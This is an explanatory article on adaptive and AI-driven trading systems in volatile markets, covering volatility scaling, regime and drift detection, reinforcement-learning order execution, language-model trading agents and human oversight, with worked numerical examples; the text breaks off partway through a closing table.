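# Adaptive AI trading in volatile markets: gains, overfitting and human oversight

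## What adaptive trading systems are and what volatility does to them

An adaptive trading system is a computer program that changes its forecasts, position sizes or orders in response to new market data. Some are a few lines of arithmetic that cut a fund's shareholdings when prices start to swing. Others refit a statistical model every night, or get buy and sell recommendations from a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

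Adapting matters most when markets are volatile, but it is also hardest then, because a system can learn only from past data, which contain few crises. Disputes about how to test these systems, what they earn and how much authority to give them stem mostly from this problem.

### One trade, from data to review

An imaginary fund with $200 million of capital invests in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, through futures, contracts whose value rises and falls with the index. Its managers want to keep the fund's *volatility*, the standard deviation of its returns, near 10% a year. Volatility grows roughly with the square root of time, so a market with a daily standard deviation of 1% has an annual volatility of about 16% (1% times the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year).

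The system uses recent prices and option prices to forecast volatility. Many systems also forecast returns, but this one does not. It calculates its position size by multiplying its capital by its target volatility and dividing by the forecast. If it has $200 million of capital, a 10% target and a 20% forecast, it holds $200 million × 10 ÷ 20, or $100 million of futures.

Three weeks later, the market has become more volatile and the forecast has risen to 50%. The same formula now gives $40 million, so the system has to sell $60 million of futures. Its order specifies how many contracts to sell, how many pieces to split the sale into, and the lowest price to accept. The fill is the contracts sold and the prices the fund got for them, which in a fast market can be well below the price on the screen a moment earlier. In the review, the managers compare the fill prices with the screen price,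 and the forecast with the volatility that followed, then decide whether to change anything.

| Stage | What can adapt | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The sources the system reads and how far back it looks | Cutting off a faulty price feed |
| Forecast | The model's parameters, or the choice of model | Replacing a forecast that misses known news |
| Position size | The exposure, as forecast risk changes | Capping the position or reducing it by hand |
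| Order | Timing, price limits and the number of pieces | Accepting, delaying or cancelling the order |
| Fill | The pace of the remaining pieces | Halting the rest (completed trades stand) |
| Review | The settings for the next round | Refitting the model, retiring it or leaving it alone |

A person can be added to this sequence in two ways. Under *human approval* (often called "human in the loop"), the $60 million sale waits until a manager accepts it. Under *human supervision* ("human on the loop"), the system sells by itself while the manager watches and can intervene. If the manager is slow, the fund holds too large a position while it waits for approval, whereas under supervision a mistaken sale may be complete before anyone stops it. Which arrangement suits which decision is disputed.

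### Describing risk and results

*Leverage* is the size of a position relative to the capital behind it. The imaginary fund has a leverage of 0.5 when it holds $100 million of futures. If it held $600 million, its leverage would be 3, and a 10% fall in the index would cost it 30% of its capital. *Drawdown* is the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far. A portfolio that rises from $200 million to $240 million and then falls to $180 million has a drawdown of 25%, although its owner has lost only 10% of the original $200 million.

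The usual score for a strategy is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what short-term government bills pay) divided by the volatility of that return. A fund that returns 9% while bills pay 4%, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

A good score can come simply from owning shares in a good year. Analysts therefore split a return into *market exposure*, the part earned by holding the market or a known style such as cheap shares, and *alpha*, the remainder, which may reflect skill. If the market beats Treasury bills by 10 percentage points, and a fund with half its capital in the market beats them by 7, exposure accounts for 5 points and alpha for 2.

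Before trading real money, designers run a *backtest*, a simulation of how the strategy would have traded on past data. For example, a backtest over 2010 to 2025 might show $100 growing to $300. The constant risk is *overfitting*, or fitting the strategy to accidents of past data that will not recur. An overfitted strategy usually does much worse on new data. It might earn 15% a year on the data used to tune it and 1% a year afterwards.

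### Four types of system and who uses them

The imaginary fund runs a fixed-rule algorithm. Its position changes with the market, but the formula stays the same until a person edits it. Real funds of this design are called volatility-control funds. HedgeCo.Net, a hedge-fund news site, reported bank estimates that put their total size at $300 billion to $500 billion in *Volatility-Control Funds Neared Record Equity Exposure, Raising Selloff Risk* (2026).

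With a re-estimated statistical model, the program also recalculates the model's parameters. Each night, it might use the latest 500 days of prices to refit the relation between this week's volatility and next week's. The same shock can then produce a different forecast this year than it would have last year. This type includes machine-learning models that a firm retrains on a schedule.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually in a simulator built from past data, and receives a numerical reward after each one, such as profit minus trading costs. Over many rounds it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It need not produce an explicit forecast, which makes it harder for a person to step in at the forecasting stage.

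A language-model trading agent prompts a large language model, typically with prices, news and current holdings, to choose what to buy and sell, then sends the resulting orders to a broker or a simulator. A change in the input text can change the agent's behaviour overnight, without retraining.

Surveys tend to ask about "AI" or "algorithms" in general, so adoption figures do not clearly separate these types. Hedge funds routinely use algorithms to carry out orders. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* cites a 2025 survey by the trade magazine The TRADE in which about 63% of respondents relied on algorithms for more than half of their trading. That figure includes both algorithms that follow fixed rules and those that learn.

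Generative AI, which includes language models, is about as common, but mostly as an assistant. AllMind's *How Hedge Funds Are Using AI in 2026*, a software vendor's summary of work by the hedge-fund trade body AIMA, reports that 95% of 150 fund managers used it in 2025. It adds that "use" can mean anything from an approved assistant to a repeatable investment workflow. *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions*, by the law firm Cooley, summarises a Center for Audit Quality survey in which 68% of institutional investors made extensive or moderate use of AI in research and decisions. InvestmentNews' *AI adoption in investing hits inflection point* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,100 private investors in 19 countries used AI tools for investment decisions, though the survey came from BridgeWise, which works in AI investing.

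Asset managers use AI much more often than they give it authority to act. The investment consultancy Mercer surveyed 131 asset managers in February 2026 for *AI is boosting asset managers' investment operations* (2026). Of these, 55% had integrated AI into at least one investment process and another 27% were piloting it, but only 5% gave it autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over recommendations or trades. Mercer found AI most often in the early stages of a trade, such as research, processing unstructured data and generating trading signals, and far less often in portfolio construction or execution. "Our AI outputs provide the start of our process, not the conclusion," said Matthew Lyberg, head of AI at Manulife Wealth & Asset Management, in an article that WTOP republished.

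Mercer's headline figures do not count reinforcement learning or language-model trading agents separately, but among these managers any AI agent that trades without human approval would have to fall within the 5%. People do not necessarily make the other 95% of decisions. A volatility-control fund, for example, sells according to a formula that its managers may well not call AI.

### What changes when markets turn volatile

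On 2 April 2025 the US government announced higher tariffs than investors had expected. Within days, S&P 500 futures were more than 20% below their February peak. CME Group, which runs the exchange where these futures trade, examined the episode closely in *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth*.

Price moves grew first. The daily move implied by option prices rose from about 1.3% in the week of 17 March to 3.1% in the week of 7 April, or from roughly 21% to 49% at an annual rate, so the imaginary fund's jump from 20% to 50% is realistic. Traders call such a shift a change of *regime*. A regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations behave in roughly the same way. A year might have 46 weeks with volatility near 15% and six with volatility near 45%, and the average for the year would not describe either regime.

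*Liquidity*, meaning how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much, fell at the same time. Most of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. The gap between their best buying and selling prices is the spread, and the quantity on offer is the depth of the order book. Michael Fleming of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explains in *How Has Treasury Market Liquidity Fared in 2025?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) that volatility makes it riskier for market makers to take on positions, so they widen the spread and post less depth.

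In S&P 500 futures, the average spread rose from 0.004% to 0.010% of the price. Mid-morning depth fell by about 27% in the week to 31 March and by a further 68% by 7 April, a total fall of more than three quarters. Yet trading volume on 7 April was about double its first-quarter average. CME Group argues that depth alone exaggerates the problem because market makers were refilling the order book quickly. CME operates this market and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its own estimates show that trading became clearly more expensive. A trade of about $59 million at the market's opening cost 2.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in mid-March and 5.4 in the week of 7 April. At those rates, the cost of the imaginary fund's $60 million sale would rise from about $12,600 to $32,400.

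A designer could try to build this into the system with a common rule of thumb:

estimated cost = spread + daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)

For the week of 7 April, with an order of $55 million and daily volume of about $685 billion, the formula gives a cost of 0.010% + 3.096% × 0.009, or 0.038%. The actual cost averaged 0.048%. In the calm week of 17 March, the estimated and actual costs were both 0.014%. One bad week is a small sample, but the error was of the dangerous kind, because the formula underestimated the cost just when a volatility-controlled fund had the most to sell.

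Correlations also often rise in a sell-off, which weakens diversification. If a portfolio is split equally between two assets, each with a volatility of 20%, an increase in their correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the portfolio's volatility from 15.5% to 19%, even though each asset's volatility stays the same.

This is only a tendency, however, and the sell-off in AI shares in November 2026 was a mixed case. *Dispersion trades weather AI selloff, for now* (Bartholomew, 2026) reported gains of almost 7% on some versions of a trade that profits when individual shares swing more than the index, which is hard to reconcile with all shares falling together. On 20 November, Nvidia lost 13.8% while the cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7% (*S&P 500 suffers longest losing streak since the pandemic*, Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). But the main Japanese and South Korean indexes each fell more than 5% overnight,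 so spreading money across countries would have helped less than spreading it across industries.

Finally, some investors sell because they have to. A leveraged fund that takes losses may need to sell at any price to repay its lenders. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting leverage contributed to the rise in French government bond yields (yields rise when bond prices fall). The evidence is less settled for the US government bond market in April 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (2026) notes that some analyses point to the unwinding of swap spread trades (bets on the gap between bond yields and related interest rates), while others point to foreign investors' reluctance to hold the bonds.

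Adaptive systems can be forced to sell by their own rules. At the start of October 2026, a typical volatility-control fund with a 10% target held about 88% of its assets in shares. Barclays estimated that even a mildly bearish turn could push that below 40% and lead such funds to sell more than $100 billion. The market did turn, and Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, put their sales between mid-October and late November at about $400 billion.

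That number is hard to reconcile with total assets of $300 billion to $500 billion unless it counts repeated sales or a wider group of funds, so the direction of the flow is more reliable than its size. Formulas did not drive all the selling. Analysts cited in *I told you so* (Kawa, 2026) identified private investors as massive sellers on 5 November, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4%.

### A past with few crises

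Adaptive trading systems may have little data from volatile markets to learn from. The Federal Reserve's *Order Flow Imbalances and Amplification of Price Movements* (2025) plots volatility against depth for the ten-year US government bond from January 2010 to October 2025 and highlights three periods of stress: the pandemic in 2020, the bank failures of 2023 and the tariff shock of 2025. These periods cover 51 of nearly 4,000 business days, a little over 1%. The count depends on how stress is defined, but a model that weights every day equally will learn almost entirely from calm days.

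The few crises also differ from one another. At the worst of the pandemic sell-off in March 2020, a $33 million trade in S&P 500 futures cost 10 basis points by CME Group's measure. In April 2025, a trade nearly twice as large cost about half as much. A system tuned to the first crisis would have overestimated costs in the second and might have skipped worthwhile trades.

Some regularities do seem to carry over from one crisis to the next. Fleming compared price impact (how far a given amount of net buying or selling moves the price) with volatility in the five-year US government bond, week by week since 2005, and found that 2025 fit the historical relationship. So the link between trading costs and volatility may be fairly stable, even if the cost of trading in the next crisis can't be known in advance. The designer of an adaptive system is betting that it has found links of that kind, and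 has only a handful of crises to check them against.

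## Choosing what adapts and how fast

The designer of an adaptive trading system decides which parts of it new data can change and how much weight to give recent days. Heavy weighting makes the system respond early to a crisis, but also to a lot of noise. Light weighting keeps it steady, but it may still hold calm-market positions weeks into a crisis. The methods below are ordered roughly from simplest to most complex. All of them involve this tradeoff, and the complex ones have not generally managed it better.

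### Rolling re-estimation

The simplest way to adapt is to refit a model at regular intervals on a *rolling window*, a fixed-length stretch of the most recent data. In a 250-day window, each new day replaces one from about a year ago. The simplest model has a single parameter, daily volatility.

Suppose daily volatility jumps from 1% to 3% and stays there. After 25 trading days, a tenth of the 250-day window comes from the new regime. The estimate averages variances (squared volatilities), so it is √(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3²), or 1.34%, less than half the true figure. After 125 days, about half a year, half the window is still old data and the estimate is 2.24%. A fund that sizes its positions in inverse proportion to this estimate then holds about a third more than it should.

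A short window picks up changes in volatility sooner but gives noisier estimates. If returns follow a normal distribution, a volatility estimate from n days has a typical error of about 1/√(2n) of its value, which is 4.5% for 250 days and 16% for 20 days. The errors are larger in practice because real returns include more extreme days than a normal distribution does. A fund with a 20-day window would often change its position by a sixth even when volatility had not changed.

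Some recent methods therefore choose the window again each day. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, forecast the size of rare large losses on the S&P 500. Their method fits a forecast to a long window and compares how well it describes a recent period, such as the latest 50 days, with a fit to those 50 days alone. The long-window fit can't do better on this check, so the method tests whether it does worse than chance would explain. It resamples the 50 days many times, refits each time and records how much the scores vary. It rejects any window that fails this test against a shorter one and uses the longest window left.

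The table shows average forecast losses, where lower is better. The "earlier adaptive method" is Huang and Wang's, which Li and colleagues built on.

| Window | 2006–2025 | 2008 crisis | Pandemic | 2025 tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen daily by resampling | 2.26 | 3.25 | 4.05 | 2.31 |
| Earlier adaptive method | 2.31 | 3.19 | 3.88 | 2.39 |
| 250 days | 2.36 | 3.66 | 4.18 | 2.39 |
| 750 days | 2.42 | 4.04 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
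| All past data | 2.44 | 4.18 | 4.14 | 2.33 |

Resampling did best over the whole period, but the earlier method scored best in 2008 and in the pandemic. Li and colleagues think the earlier method overreacts to passing shocks, because its forecasts spike on extreme days. Overreacting does little harm if the shock is the start of something bigger. In 2025 the shock faded within weeks, and the 750-day window did best. The earlier method was barely better than a plain 250-day window.

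The right window length also depends on the model, since a complex model needs more data. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose the window and the model together to predict the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Their results show that shortening the window in a crisis is only sometimes a good idea. In the 1990 recession, their procedure explained 2.7% of the variation in returns, measured against a forecast of zero. The shortest fixed window explained 0.9%, and the longer ones did worse than forecasting zero. But the best long window nearly matched the procedure in the recessions of 2001 (11.7% against 12.5%) and 2008 (3.9% against 4.1%).

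How often a system refits can matter more than how much past data it uses for each refit. In Chassot and Audrino's *HARd to Beat* (2024), the accuracy of a simple linear volatility model depended heavily on how often it was refitted. With daily refits, it made little difference whether the model used two years of data or four. The study compared a linear model refitted daily with machine-learning models trained only once, so the comparison favored the linear model.

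Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026), in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*, compared linear regression with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. They refitted both monthly, with the same 18 inputs, for 21 funds and shares from January 2020 to October 2026. XGBoost forecast clearly worse than linear regression when each had only the latest four years of data. With all the data since 2004, the gap shrank by 85%, though linear regression stayed ahead. About three quarters of the improvement came from 2020, possibly because a four-year window at the start of that year held nothing like the pandemic, whereas the longer history included 2008. If so, leaving old crises out of the data harms a flexible model's forecasts more than a simple one's.

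### Scaling positions to volatility

Volatility scaling is the rule that the imaginary fund already follows, in which the position shrinks as forecast volatility rises. A common way to make the forecast is an exponentially weighted average, in which each day counts for slightly less than the day after it:

new variance forecast = 0.94 × old variance forecast + 0.06 × (latest return)²

If a fund forecasts volatility of 1% a day and the market suddenly falls 5%, the new variance forecast is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so the volatility forecast rises to √2.44, or about 1.56%. The fund then cuts its position to 1/1.56 of its former size, a reduction of about 36%. With $200 million of capital and a volatility target of 10% a year, it was holding about $126 million of futures when the market fell. It lost $6.3 million on that full position before it started selling down to roughly $80 million.

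Whether the cut was wise depends on what volatility does next. If the market goes back to moves of about 1% a day, the forecast takes 11 trading days to lose half of its excess variance, and the position is still 24% too small at that point. If daily volatility has risen to 3% and stays there, the forecast closes half of the gap in variance in about 11 days, whereas the 250-day window would take 125.

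Plain scaling also never checks whether the fund has hit its volatility target. *Single-Asset Adaptive Leveraged Volatility Control* (2026) adds a feedback loop that measures the strategy's own recent volatility, compares it with the target and corrects the position. In a test on a US share fund with a 15% target, plain scaling missed the target by 2.3 percentage points on average and the feedback version by 0.4, although both averaged 14.9% over the whole test. The comparison somewhat favours the feedback version because the score uses the same kind of running estimate that steers the position. Like plain scaling, the feedback version can't reduce the first loss.

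### The dispute over what scaling is worth

Most of the enthusiasm for volatility scaling as a source of profit goes back to *Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (Moreira and Muir, 2017). Each month, Moreira and Muir divided exposure by the previous month's *variance*, a stronger response than dividing by volatility. The 5% day above would cut an inverse-variance position by 59% instead of 36%. For the US stock market from 1926 to 2015, they found an alpha of 4.9% a year and a Sharpe ratio 25% higher than the market's. One dollar grew to about $20,000, against $4,000 for the market. The strategy sold almost everything in the autumn of 2008 and bought again as volatility fell.

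Moreira and Muir's explanation was that high volatility this month predicts high volatility next month but does little to predict next month's return, so an investor who stays fully invested takes extra risk without extra expected return. The argument depends on that claim about returns. In standard portfolio theory, the best position is proportional to expected return divided by variance. If expected returns do not change with volatility, the position should be inversely proportional to variance, as in Moreira and Muir's rule. If they rise in proportion to volatility, the position should shrink more gently, in inverse proportion to volatility. If they rise in proportion to variance, the position should stay the same.

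*On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios* (Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2020) tests the same scaling on 103 equity strategies. The scaled version had the higher Sharpe ratio in 53 cases and the original in 50. The improvement was statistically significant for only eight strategies, most of which buy recent winners.

Cederburg and colleagues reproduced the positive alphas in 77 of the 103 cases. But such an alpha comes from a mix of the scaled and unscaled portfolios, and an investor can work out the best mix only after seeing the whole period. When they estimated the mix from past data alone, as a real investor must, it did worse than the original strategy in 72 of the 103 cases, measured by return minus a penalty for risk. For the market itself, the real-time mix had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.46 without scaling. They traced the failure to unstable relationships,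 since the best mix in one period was a poor guide to the next.

More recent data also give the larger claim little support. Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, reran Moreira and Muir's rule on the S&P 500 from 2000 to January 2026 and got a Sharpe ratio of 0.407, against 0.335 for buying and holding. Most of the gain came from the long decline of 2000 to 2004. From 2003 onwards, the rule's ratio was 0.488, barely above the 0.471 for buying and holding.

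They also found that the S&P 500 returned an annualized 23.4% in the month after days of very high implied volatility and 10.6% after days of very low implied volatility, with almost equal Sharpe ratios of 0.94 and 0.92. This looks like the middle case above, in which returns rise in step with volatility, although the confidence interval for the difference in returns just includes zero. All five authors work for Janus Henderson, which sells dynamic allocation strategies, but this result offers little support for simple scaling.

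The case for scaling to limit losses is much better. In *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026), a scaled equity portfolio had the same Sharpe ratio as the unscaled one, 0.73, but its largest drawdown was 18% instead of 28%. Appiah and colleagues simulated a 10% volatility target on SPY, a large S&P 500 fund, from January 2020 to November 2026, using several forecasts. The table includes the 0.94 average and GARCH, a statistical model that estimates from the data how strongly variance responds to the latest return.

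| Forecast behind the position | Yearly turnover (times capital) | Sharpe, no trading costs | Sharpe, costs of 0.10% | Sharpe, costs of 0.25% | Largest drawdown, no costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 average | 4.9 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 13% |
| GARCH, four-year window | 10.7 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 12% |
| XGBoost, four-year window | 24.2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 16% |
| Buy and hold | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 34% |

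All three scaled versions at least halved the drawdown. The differences in Sharpe ratio before costs are too small to mean much over less than seven years. After costs, turnover determines the ranking, and the formula with one fixed number easily beats the machine-learning model. A futures fund's trading costs are lower than those in the 0.10% column (CME Group's estimates for April 2025 came to about 0.05%), which makes GARCH more competitive.

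Scaling still earned much less than buy and hold in a rising market. Before costs, $100 grew to $176 with the 0.94 average and to $260 with buy and hold, partly because cash earned no interest in the simulation. The simulation also let the fund trade at the same closing price it had used for the forecast, which nobody can do exactly. The results suggest that scaling makes returns steadier and drawdowns smaller, but the evidence that it raises the Sharpe ratio is weak.

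### Detecting a change of regime

Scaling treats volatility as a dial. Regime detection treats it more like a switch. A two-state *hidden Markov model* assumes that the market is always in either a calm or a turbulent state, which nobody can observe directly, and that it moves between them with fixed probabilities. After each return, the system updates the probability that the market is turbulent:

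new p = p × T ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × C)

Here p is the probability before the return arrived, T is the likelihood of a return of that size in the turbulent state, and C is its likelihood in the calm state. For normally distributed returns with mean zero and volatility σ, the likelihood is proportional to (1/σ) × exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the return.

Suppose daily volatility is 1% in the calm state and 3% in the turbulent state, and p starts at 5%. After a 2% fall, T is 0.267 and C is 0.135, so p rises only to about 9%. If the fall is 4% instead, T is 0.137 but C is just 0.0003, because a calm market almost never moves that far, and p jumps to about 96%.

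Before the next return, the system adjusts p for the chance that the market changed state overnight. Suppose a turbulent market has a 95% chance of staying turbulent and a calm one has a 1% chance of turning turbulent. If the 4% fall was a fluke and the next three days bring moves of 0.5%, p drops to 79%, 53% and then 28%. The false alarm ends within days, whereas the shock would take weeks to fade from the 0.94 average.

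This detector is slower to detect a gradual decline. With the same settings, the market has to fall by 2% on five consecutive days before p passes 50%, and by then it has lost almost 10%. A sudden rise of 4% sets off the same alarm as a 4% fall, because the model uses only the size of the move. The detector also depends on an estimate of what turbulence looks like, which comes from the few crises in the data.

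Firms can run the same method at much higher speed. *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books* (2026) refits a three-state version each day on the previous 24 hours of second-by-second order-book data and updates its alarm threshold every 30 minutes from that day's readings. Updating the threshold keeps the number of alarms manageable, but on a day that is turbulent throughout, the method probably gradually comes to treat turbulence as normal.

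As a first approximation, the fund should act when p, the probability of a real change, times the cost of missing it exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 25%, so the fund would hold through the 2% fall and sell after the 4% fall. This rule leaves out the option of waiting a day for more evidence. *Regime Detection in Latent Factor Models* (Engelund, 2026) includes that option by treating detection as a stopping problem, in which the system weighs false alarms, delay and the risk of picking the wrong regime each time new data arrive. In simulated markets this could beat simpler rules that plug an estimate into a formula, though real markets may not follow the equations used to simulate them.

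More elaborate detectors learn for themselves what a regime looks like, but their record so far is modest. In *FinRegimeBench*, Han and Qu (2026) trained neural networks on one class of assets (shares, currencies or cryptocurrencies) and tested whether they could sort another class into regimes better than a simple grouping of volatility and correlation figures. Some did slightly better on average in 2023 and 2024, but the gains did not persist across other periods. The comparison also depended on choices such as how the researchers defined the "true" regimes. For instance, defining regimes by a volatility threshold favours a method that groups days by volatility.

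### Watching for drift and reweighting models

A strategy can stop working without any visible change in volatility, for example because too many competitors have copied it. *Drift detection* can catch this without identifying the new regime. It monitors a running statistic, such as the forecast error or the strategy's profit, and raises an alarm when that statistic moves too far from its usual level.

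The classic tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each day, the system divides the squared return by the forecast variance, giving a ratio that averages 1 if the forecast is right. It adds this ratio to a running total, subtracts an allowance of 1.5 and resets the total to zero if it is negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 10. If true volatility doubles while the forecast stays the same, the ratio averages 4, the total grows by 2.5 a day and the alarm comes after about four days. A single 5% move when forecast volatility is 1% gives a ratio of 25 and triggers the alarm at once, whether or not the change lasts. Designers can reduce this sensitivity by taking logarithms or capping the ratio, but the system then responds more slowly to a real crash.

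*A New Application of Hoeffding's Inequality Can Give Traders Early Warning* (2025) applies a different test to the strategy's own results. It defines a regime change as the point at which a trading strategy stops being effective. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded outcomes can stray from its expected value by chance. For outcomes that are either wins or losses, it gives:

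probability of a gap of at least ε after n trades ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Suppose a strategy should win 55% of its trades but has been winning 45%, a gap of 10 percentage points. After 100 trades, the upper limit on the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is 27%, which is too high to justify stopping the strategy. The limit falls below 5% only after about 185 trades, or nearly nine months at one trade per trading day. The test is appealing because it assumes almost nothing about the distribution of outcomes. But it is far too slow to protect against a crash, and it assumes that trades are independent, which is false when losses cluster.

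An alarm does not determine what to do next. *Online reweighting* keeps several models running and gives more weight to those that have done well lately. After every round, the standard version multiplies each model's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights shift, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

When a crisis begins, a calm-market model might have 95% of the weight and a crisis model 5%. If the crisis model's loss is then lower by one unit every day and η is 0.5, its weight exceeds the calm-market model's after six days. If years of calm had already reduced its weight to 0.01%, this would take 19 days. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) describes the general problem that standard online algorithms are slow to unlearn an early advantage. A simple remedy is to guarantee every model a minimum weight.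 In the hidden Markov model, the 1% chance of turning turbulent has the same effect, since it keeps the probability of turbulence from sinking to zero during a long calm.

Some systems change the weights only after a drift alarm. *When the Rules Change* (2026) blends two trading signals and treats a large enough difference between their recent and reference distributions as a regime shift. This avoids constant small adjustments, but the result then depends on another threshold. No weighting scheme helps if every model in the pool was trained on data from the same calm years.

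### Learning to execute an order

Reinforcement learning suits problems where one action affects the options that remain, such as splitting up a large sale. The imaginary fund has to sell $60 million of futures within half an hour. If it sells quickly, its own orders push the price down, but if it sells slowly, the market may fall before it has finished.

The *state* is what the program observes at each step, such as the amount left to sell, the minutes left, the spread and the depth of the order book. The *action* is how much to offer now and at what price. The *reward* is the money received compared with what the sale would have brought in at the starting price, minus a penalty for anything left unsold at the end. The penalty is needed because a program rewarded only for the price of each small trade would keep waiting for a better one.

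In the simplest version, the program keeps a table of the expected cost of finishing the sale for each combination of state and action. After every simulated step it corrects one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (cost just paid + lowest estimated cost from the next state − old estimate)

If the old estimate was $6,000, the step cost $1,000 and the best course from the next state is expected to cost $7,000, the new estimate is $6,200. Over many thousands of simulated sales, the estimates for the first minutes come to reflect what happens in the last. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states.

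A trained program can respond to a wider spread within a fraction of a second. But firms usually stop the program from learning before it trades real money, because learning requires trying actions that may be bad. After that, it can adapt to market conditions only in ways it practised in the simulator.

The two versions fail differently in states that never occurred in training. The table still contains its starting values for those states. If those values are zero, an untried action appears to cost nothing and the program chooses it, which is useful in a simulator but dangerous in a market. A neural network produces an action for any input by extrapolating from its training states, usually with no sign that the action is extrapolated.

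A program trained in calm markets might have learned to wait whenever the spread widened, because spreads usually narrowed again within a minute. In a market like April 2025's, it would wait while the price fell, then have to sell most of the $60 million into a thin order book just before the deadline. Simulators built from past data add another error if they leave out how the program's own orders move the price, an effect that is largest when the order book is thin.

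*Market Regime Council* similarly criticizes deep reinforcement learning in trading generally for using the same network in rising, volatile and falling markets. Designers can add artificial crises to the simulator, but they have to guess what the next real one will look like. A simpler precaution is to switch to a fixed schedule of equal-sized trades when the current spread or depth is outside the range seen in training.

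Reinforcement learning can also have a smaller role, such as controlling how fast another part of the system adapts. *Adaptive Regime-Aware Stock Price Prediction Using Autoencoder-Gated Dual Node Transformers* (2026) uses it to adjust the threshold at which a share-price forecasting system treats market conditions as unusual, with the system's prediction errors as feedback. Mistakes then affect a forecast, which other parts of the system can still check before an order is placed.

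### Agents that adapt through text

A language-model trading agent adapts through the text the model receives, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The program can retrieve notes on earlier trades from a memory when they seem relevant and add them to the prompt. Tools let the model request a calculation or search for news. The delay in adapting is the time between calls to the model, which might be a minute or a day, plus the time the model takes to answer.

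This gives such agents an advantage that the other methods lack. The tariff announcement of 2 April 2025 was public before the worst price moves. A volatility forecast based on returns could not respond until those moves had begun, but an agent that read the announcement could in principle have cut its position first. *Keynesian Folly* (2026), an opinion article on the CFA Institute's blog, argues that models can only reflect the past and can't anticipate events such as a central-bank intervention that changes how prices behave overnight. This objection is strong against systems that use only prices but weaker against one that reads the central bank's statement within seconds, although that system may still not know how the statement will affect prices.

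The agent's reliance on text also creates weaknesses. Notes from several calm years may all record that buying after a fall worked well, and the agent will retrieve them just when the market falls. A faulty tool or a misleading headline can change a decision at once, because no averaging over past days dampens its effect. A warning about volatility in the prompt does not guarantee a smaller position either. Some agents in live tests chose their leverage with little regard to volatility, as a later section describes. It is therefore safer for ordinary code to scale the position for volatility after the agent has chosen a direction.

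Another option is to run several agents and adapt the weight given to each. *Market Regime Council* claims that with frozen parameters, all adaptation has to happen in these weights, which seems too strong given what memory and tools can change. Its system bases the weights on *Shapley values*, a game theory method that credits each member with its average contribution across all the groups it could join. If agent A earns 2 alone, agent B earns 1 alone and together they earn 4, A adds 2 when it joins first and 3 when it joins second, so A's credit is 2.5 and B's is 1.5.

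A separate program scores the state of the market and raises or lowers the agents' weights accordingly. Without it, an agent that happened to do well in the first weeks could dominate for a long time. Keeping the score outside the agents also prevents one misread headline from distorting both the trading decision and the judgement of how much to trust it.

### Reacting late and reacting to noise

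The same setting controls both delay and noise in a volatility forecast. The 250-day window has a typical error of about 4.5% and needs 125 days to close half the gap after a jump in variance. The 0.94 average needs only about 11 days, but its typical error is about 12%. No choice of weights removes both problems, because a few days of data contain limited information. A designer can overcome this limit only by adding other information, such as option prices or news.

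A detector that raises the alarm every day will catch every crisis, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. *Scale or speed?* (2026) holds hidden Markov detectors, a CUSUM and other methods to the same limit of 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 false alarms per 1,000 observations. It picks each method's settings on one set of data, then measures detection and delay on another. With daily data, a limit of 1 means one false alarm in about four years, and a limit of 5 means one roughly every ten months. A fund's managers can more easily discuss which of those rates they would accept than which raw probability threshold to use.

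The cost of a false alarm depends mostly on the market's next move. If the imaginary fund sells $60 million of futures and buys them back, trading costs at April 2025 rates come to about $65,000. If the market rises by 5% in between, the fund also misses a $3 million gain, the same amount it would have saved if the market had fallen by 5%. So whether a fund should respond fast depends mainly on how much more it can afford to lose. A leveraged fund should accept many false alarms if another 5% fall would force it to sell everything, while a pension fund with no debt and a horizon of decades can respond slowly.

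How fast to get back into the market deserves a separate decision from how fast to get out. Alankar and colleagues found that Moreira and Muir's rule lost 0.94% a month when volatility was high and still rising, against 1.80% for holding the market. When volatility was high but falling, a slower signal that added exposure earned 1.92% a month, against 1.76%. They suggest that cutting early and returning as volatility recedes would beat either rule alone, but leave the test to future work. The differences are modest, and Alankar and colleagues call their signal an in-sample illustration.

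Fast settings have two other drawbacks that such comparisons don't show. Every window, weight or threshold a designer tries counts as another trial in tests for overfitting, and funds with similar fast rules may all sell at once.

| Method | What speaks for it | If it reacts too slowly | If it reacts too quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling re-estimation | Simple, easy to check, works with any model | Old data hide the new regime for months | Parameters jump about, and a flexible model forgets past crises |
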